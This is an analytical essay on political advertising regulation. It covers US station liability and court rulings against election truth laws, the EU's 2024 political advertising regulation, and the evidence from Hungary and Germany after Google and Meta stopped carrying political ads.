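Outside groups have no right to airtime, and a station that runs a group's ad can be liable for it. If the ad attacks a public figure, the person suing must show that the station knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Campaigns therefore have their lawyers send the station a takedown letter with evidence against the ad, so that it can't later claim it didn't know. The station usually asks the group for its sources, then keeps the ad, requests a change or stops running it.

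In April 2020, Donald Trump's campaign sued WJFW, a small station in northern Wisconsin, over an ad from the super PAC Priorities USA. The ad spliced clips of Trump so that he seemed to call the coronavirus a hoax. If Joe Biden's campaign had placed the same ad with Biden's voice in it, the station could not have rejected it over its content or been held liable for it.

The rule has similar effects on AI ads. A Texas station couldn't have rejected Ken Paxton's ad with an AI-generated James Talarico because of its content, but it could have refused the AI ads that Citizens for Sanity posted about Talarico.

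It is unclear whether station review makes outside groups' ads more accurate. Groups have good reason to keep their sources ready, because losing airtime in the last week of a campaign hurts them. But stations earn money from the ads, and each station makes its own decision, so one may pull an ad that another keeps running. Because defamation law protects reputations, a false claim about what a bill would cost also creates little legal risk for the station.

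A researcher could compare the claims a group makes on television with those it makes online, where platforms face little such liability. If station review matters, the television claims should be more accurate. The comparison would also show whether groups move rejected claims to the internet.

If a station rejects a group's ad, the group could hope that its candidate will make the claim instead. But the sponsorship experiments found that voters tend to punish candidates for attacks they make in their own names. A candidate who wants a damaging lie to air on television must therefore choose between running it in their own ad, which nobody can block, and leaving it to a group, whose ad a station can reject but voters are less likely to blame on the candidate.

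Viewers can see who paid for an ad, but they can't tell from the sponsor's name whether the station could have rejected it. Someone who assumes that a television station wouldn't broadcast a lie will trust candidates' ads too much, because these are the ones stations may not check for accuracy.

### Why American courts rejected state truth laws

A law like South Australia's would probably not survive in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on falsely claiming to have won military medals. Four of the six justices in the majority concluded that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Courts then struck down laws against false campaign statements in Ohio, Minnesota and Massachusetts.

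The Ohio case began when an anti-abortion group, the Susan B. Anthony List, planned billboards accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission, and the billboard company refused to put them up. The courts objected that anyone could file a complaint, that the commission didn't screen out frivolous ones, and that an accused speaker might not get a final decision until after the election. In the Minnesota and Massachusetts cases, judges reasoned that opponents could answer false claims with true ones, which restricts speech less than punishing the speaker.

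The strongest reply is that opponents can answer only the claims they know about. Anyone, including Driehaus, can see a false billboard, but a rival campaign rarely sees what a chatbot tells a voter in private. The argument for relying on public debate to correct lies is therefore weaker for AI agents than for the ads in these cases.

A legislature could also fix some of the faults that the courts found in Ohio's law by limiting the ban to important factual claims, screening complaints and setting deadlines. Better drafting would reduce the use of complaints as a political tactic but would not end it. South Australia's law applies only to material errors, and parties there still use complaints this way.

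Narrower rules do survive, such as Washington State's rule against false claims of endorsement, but a 2022 case shows how little such a rule may cover. A candidate, Chris Stearns, advertised endorsements from five organizations without mentioning that they had also endorsed his opponent. According to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Stearns, Christopher*, staff found no evidence that the campaign knew its claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. They reminded Stearns to disclose dual endorsements in future and closed the matter.

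Requiring proof of knowledge protects people who make honest mistakes, but it would also excuse many of an AI agent's falsehoods. If the opposing campaign's chatbot invents a fact about State Senator Hale, nobody on the campaign may know. The campaign could no longer plead ignorance if Hale's lawyers sent it the false answer and it left the chatbot running unchanged, just as a television station can't after a takedown letter.

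## The EU's political advertising rules and the platforms that withdrew

Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, responded to the European Union's law on political advertising by no longer carrying political ads there, starting shortly before the law began to apply. Even campaigns willing to accept the law's labels could no longer advertise on those companies' platforms in the EU. In the formal models, by contrast, a campaign covered by a rule keeps speaking to voters and changes only what it says.

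### What the law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied since October 10, 2025. It covers advertising by or for a party, candidate, officeholder or campaign group, unless the message is purely private or commercial. It also covers advertising by anyone else if it is designed and likely to influence an election, voting behavior or the making of a law. A charity that pays to promote a video against a pesticide bill therefore has to follow the same rules as a party.

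Each ad needs a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and mentions any election it concerns. A longer notice states how much was spent, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from outside the EU. The notice must also mention if an earlier version of the ad was suspended for breaking the rules. Publishers keep these notices for seven years, and online ads also go into a public archive.

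The law also lets advertisers use personal data to target online political ads only if the data came directly from the people targeted and they separately agreed to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, is illegal even with consent. The ad must disclose whether AI helped to target or deliver it, but the regulation doesn't require disclosure of AI used to write the script or generate the video. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

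The regulation requires political ads only to reveal who is speaking. It does not restrict their content or require it to be true, so an ad with an invented phone call between two politicians could comply fully if it named its sponsor.

### Political speech that needs no label

The labeling rules depend on payment. A party that posts a video on its own Facebook page doesn't have to label it if Facebook receives nothing for spreading it. If the party pays an influencer to post the same video, the label is required. Personal opinions and editorial content are exempt unless someone else pays for them.

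Text messages and phone calls are exempt too, as long as no paid advertising service is involved. A party could probably run its own chatbot on a messaging app without a label, but it might need one if it hired a firm to run the same chatbot. The targeting limits, however, also apply to work that a party does in-house.

### Why Google and Meta left

Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024. Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, explained that the law's definition could cover ads on so many issues that Google would struggle to identify such ads reliably. Google also lacked dependable data on local elections in 27 countries and expected key technical guidance only months before the deadline. It had already stopped political ads in France, Canada and Brazil over similar rules.

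Meta followed in July 2025 with *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), in which it objected to legal uncertainty and to targeting limits that it said would make ads less relevant to users. Its ban began on October 6, four days before the law began to apply. Politicians could still post without paying. TikTok had already banned political ads worldwide in 2019.

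Google's complaint that political ads are too difficult to identify is only partly convincing. Under the regulation, advertisers must declare whether an ad is political, and publishers don't have to investigate every declaration. A platform that bans political ads can't rely on these declarations in the same way, because an advertiser who declares an ad political can't run it. By withdrawing, Google therefore took on more of the work of identifying political ads itself.

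Meta's objection to the targeting limits is easier to understand, because the law could undercut the business model of large platforms, which depends on users' data (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Political ads were also a small market. Political advertisers in Germany spent about €14 million in the three months before the 2025 federal election, according to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026). A platform could reasonably decide that such sums weren't worth the cost of compliance and the risk of a fine based on its worldwide turnover.

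A campaign deciding whether to label an ad weighs the fine against the votes it wants. A platform gains nothing from those votes, so a duty placed on platforms can lead them to stop running political ads, even if campaigns would still pay for them. AI companies could respond to an honesty rule in the same way, by refusing to serve campaigns. OpenAI already forbids public-facing campaign chatbots, and a campaign it turns away can run a downloadable model instead.

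European legislators reacted angrily. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, accused Meta of a "deep allergy to transparency" and predicted that European firms that followed the rules would replace it, according to NTD's *Facebook Parent Meta to Halt Political Ads in EU*. When members questioned Meta on October 16, 2025, EUobserver pointed out that Meta's ban on political ads went further than the law required.

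The European Commission, which wrote the original proposal, published guidelines on October 8, 2025, two days before the law applied (Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*). Google had been right to expect them late. A year later, the Commission called a meeting to strengthen "legal clarity" and ease compliance (European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026)), which suggests that it took at least some of the complaints seriously.

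### Hungary before and after the ban

Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 was an important early test. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010, and its main challenger was Péter Magyar's TISZA party.

Fidesz had relied heavily on paid ads. In the first nine months of 2025, the party and its allies spent €9.2 million on Google and Meta, nearly seven times as much as all other political advertisers in Hungary combined. The figure comes from *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), a study by Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest. Some of the money passed through organizations that didn't disclose where their funds came from.

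The ban removed most of this advertising. Political Capital (2025) found that most major political advertisers had either stopped advertising or made their ads much less political. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found a clear fall in the volume of political advertising compared with earlier elections. The size of the fall is uncertain because the published figures are for spending before the ban but for the number of ads after it.

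Many ads still got through. EDMO reported 457 from Fidesz, TISZA and a smaller opposition party, the Democratic Coalition, in the first six weeks of 2026. The fact-checking site Lakmusz counted 162 that Fidesz candidates ran in January alone (*Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026)). Two of these candidates together tried to run 77 ads, and Meta stopped only 14. Meta removed one candidate's post about a poll that predicted a Fidesz victory, but a similar post about another survey appeared a few days later.

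### Four anonymous pages in one constituency

The most detailed evidence comes from a constituency near Budapest with about 76,000 voters. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's ad archive to follow four Facebook pages that targeted the constituency with AI-generated videos. Nobody has identified the people who ran the pages.

| Facebook page | Ads | Videos |
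|---|---|---|
| Not Our War | 379 | Realistic scenes of war |
| Dog Adventures | 121 | Cartoons for the Two-Tailed Dog Party and against TISZA |
| Not Our Way | 112 | Realistic scenes of war, some identical to those on Not Our War |
| For a Clean Future! | 50 | Candidates of the Democratic Coalition and TISZA, in an imitation of the Coalition's branding |

The Two-Tailed Dog Party, which won less than 1% of the vote, denied any connection with Dog Adventures. Voltsichina and colleagues think the page was probably meant to draw votes away from TISZA and help the government's candidate, who lost.

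Meta often removed ads within a day, but its system dealt with them one at a time. When an ad from the Dog Adventures page ended, a new ad with the same video appeared by the next day in 96% of cases. At one point, 17 ads were running the same video, so removing one had little effect. The number of ads also overstates the number of messages, because the page's 121 ads contained only five videos.

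Google did worse. Political Capital reported 15 ads to it that closely resembled material Meta had removed, and Google took down none of them.

The EU's notice about earlier suspensions was meant to expose relaunching. But an anonymous operator who imitates another party's branding is unlikely to fill it in honestly. Even if Meta had kept running political ads in the EU and applied the regulation, it would still have had to catch these pages itself.

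### The move to unpaid posts

Fidesz also tried to replace its ads with unpaid reach. Orbán started an online activist network called Fight Club, whose private Facebook group had about 60,000 members, and party figures told members which posts to like and share. Local and national politicians ran a second set of closed groups. Political Capital found that both networks had only a modest effect, much smaller than that of paid ads.

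Journalists at the news site Telex found about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that liked Fidesz politicians' posts. Fidesz had allied groups repeat its messages in harsher language, and its politicians posted more, especially short videos, which Facebook's algorithm favors.

Even so, posts by TISZA candidates drew twice as many reactions, although the candidates had fewer followers. Before the election, some feared the ban would make campaigning harder for the opposition. Afterward, journalists at Lakmusz judged the ban's overall effect positive, according to UTS.

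AI-generated video helped Fidesz's side partly because it seemed to get past the platforms' filters more easily. One allied group, the National Resistance Movement, ran 15 versions of an ad with an invented phone call between Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The ad reached hundreds of thousands of people before Meta removed it. The group also made a cartoon in which a fox warns animals living beside the Tisza River about a property tax.

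EDMO found that most of the AI content was easy to recognize, which limited its power to deceive. But a voter who knows that a talking fox isn't real still doesn't know who paid for it or whether TISZA planned the tax. If she has heard that Meta no longer carries political ads, she also has less reason to suspect that the cartoon is one.

### Who gained and who lost

The German evidence instead suggests that the withdrawal favored the far-right AfD, which had spent much less on ads than its main rivals. In the months before the 2025 federal election, the AfD accounted for only 2.75% of spending on political ads on the major platforms, according to Who Targets Me, a group that tracks such ads. The Greens outspent it by about ten to one, and the center-right CDU and center-left SPD each outspent it by about five to one. By the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, every party's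 paid reach had fallen almost to zero. A few hundred ads still ran, but they reached few people and few came from official campaigns.

Who Targets Me concludes that the AfD benefited most and that the loss of ads probably helped shape the result. *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (Dachwitz, 2026) also argues that the ban helps the party, but calls for more democratic social media rather than a return of the ads.

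The spending figures show which parties lost the most advertising, but not how many votes that advertising would have won them. The AfD could have done just as well if every party had kept its ads. In Hungary, TISZA won and Fidesz still took 36% of the vote, but that result doesn't show the ban's effect either, because many other things also affected the vote.

The parties that had bought the most attention lost the most from the ban. In Hungary that was the ruling party, and in Germany it was mainly the parties nearer the center, so the ban doesn't favor the same political side everywhere. It should help parties that can attract attention without paying and hurt new parties with few followers. TISZA's success in Hungary doesn't show whether the ban hurts small parties, because TISZA was already the strongest challenger.

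### Opaque ads or labeled ones?

Supporters of the outcome can argue that the law got rid of opaque advertising, and their case is strongest in Hungary. Before its ban, Meta required political ads to carry a "paid for by" line, but when that line named an allied organization, it didn't show who funded the organization. Political Capital had also found that many of the ads spread disinformation. After the ban, most of the ads' paid reach disappeared, and unpaid posts didn't fully replace it.

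Critics reply that the law removed the labeled channel for political ads and left the unlabeled ones. The labeled channel was large; *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) analyzed more than 110,000 ads that parties and candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2024 European election. After Meta and Google banned political ads, any that got through had passed as something else, so they lacked the label that voters needed. Researchers also lost evidence when Google deleted seven years of records on political ads in Europe, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025).

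Both sides can be right. Suppose a voter used to see ten political messages a week on Facebook, four of them labeled ads and six unpaid posts. She now sees seven unpaid posts a week and, every other week, an unlabeled ad that Facebook failed to block. She sees a quarter fewer political messages, but the labeled share has fallen from 40% to zero. Whether she votes more accurately depends on what the missing ads would have told her and whether she would have believed them.

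Nobody appears to have measured that. The archives show which ads ran and for how long, and studies of unpaid posts count reactions, but neither measures what voters knew. The ban also removed useful material. CJR's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) reported that European news organizations lost ads they had used to reach readers.

The elections also can't show whether the EU's label works on the largest platforms, because Google and Meta stopped running political ads in the EU before they had to use it. Hungarian voters could have learned from the label who controlled an allied group and whether its money came from public funds, which the old "paid for by" line did not include. Who Targets Me argues that the platforms would probably have stayed if the law had covered only transparency and advertiser verification, and not targeting. That would have met Meta's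 main objection, but Google might still have withdrawn over the definition of a political ad.

Comparing platforms could provide better evidence. TikTok banned political ads long before the 2025 withdrawals, so the withdrawals changed what campaigns could buy on Facebook but not what they could buy on TikTok. If the withdrawals caused the increase in unpaid political videos, the number of these videos should have risen more on Facebook than on TikTok after October 2025. Researchers could then survey voters who mainly use one platform or the other about who was behind the videos they saw and whether the claims were true.

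### Extending the rules to unpaid content

A pilot version of the EU's public archive of political ads opened for voluntary use on October 12, 2026, a year after the law began to apply, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). The archive can't show much about advertising on Google or Meta while both companies ban political ads and advertisers disguise the ones that get through. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found politicians' ads still running in Ireland in September, and Meta rejected them only after someone pointed them out.

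The Digital Services Act may reach more of what voters now see than the political advertising rules do, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections whether or not anyone paid to spread the content. The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission began consulting on new election guidelines under the act, with a focus on generative AI. Such guidelines could lead platforms to look for networks of fake accounts and repeated copies of the same video, but they would still not require a party's unpaid posts to be true.
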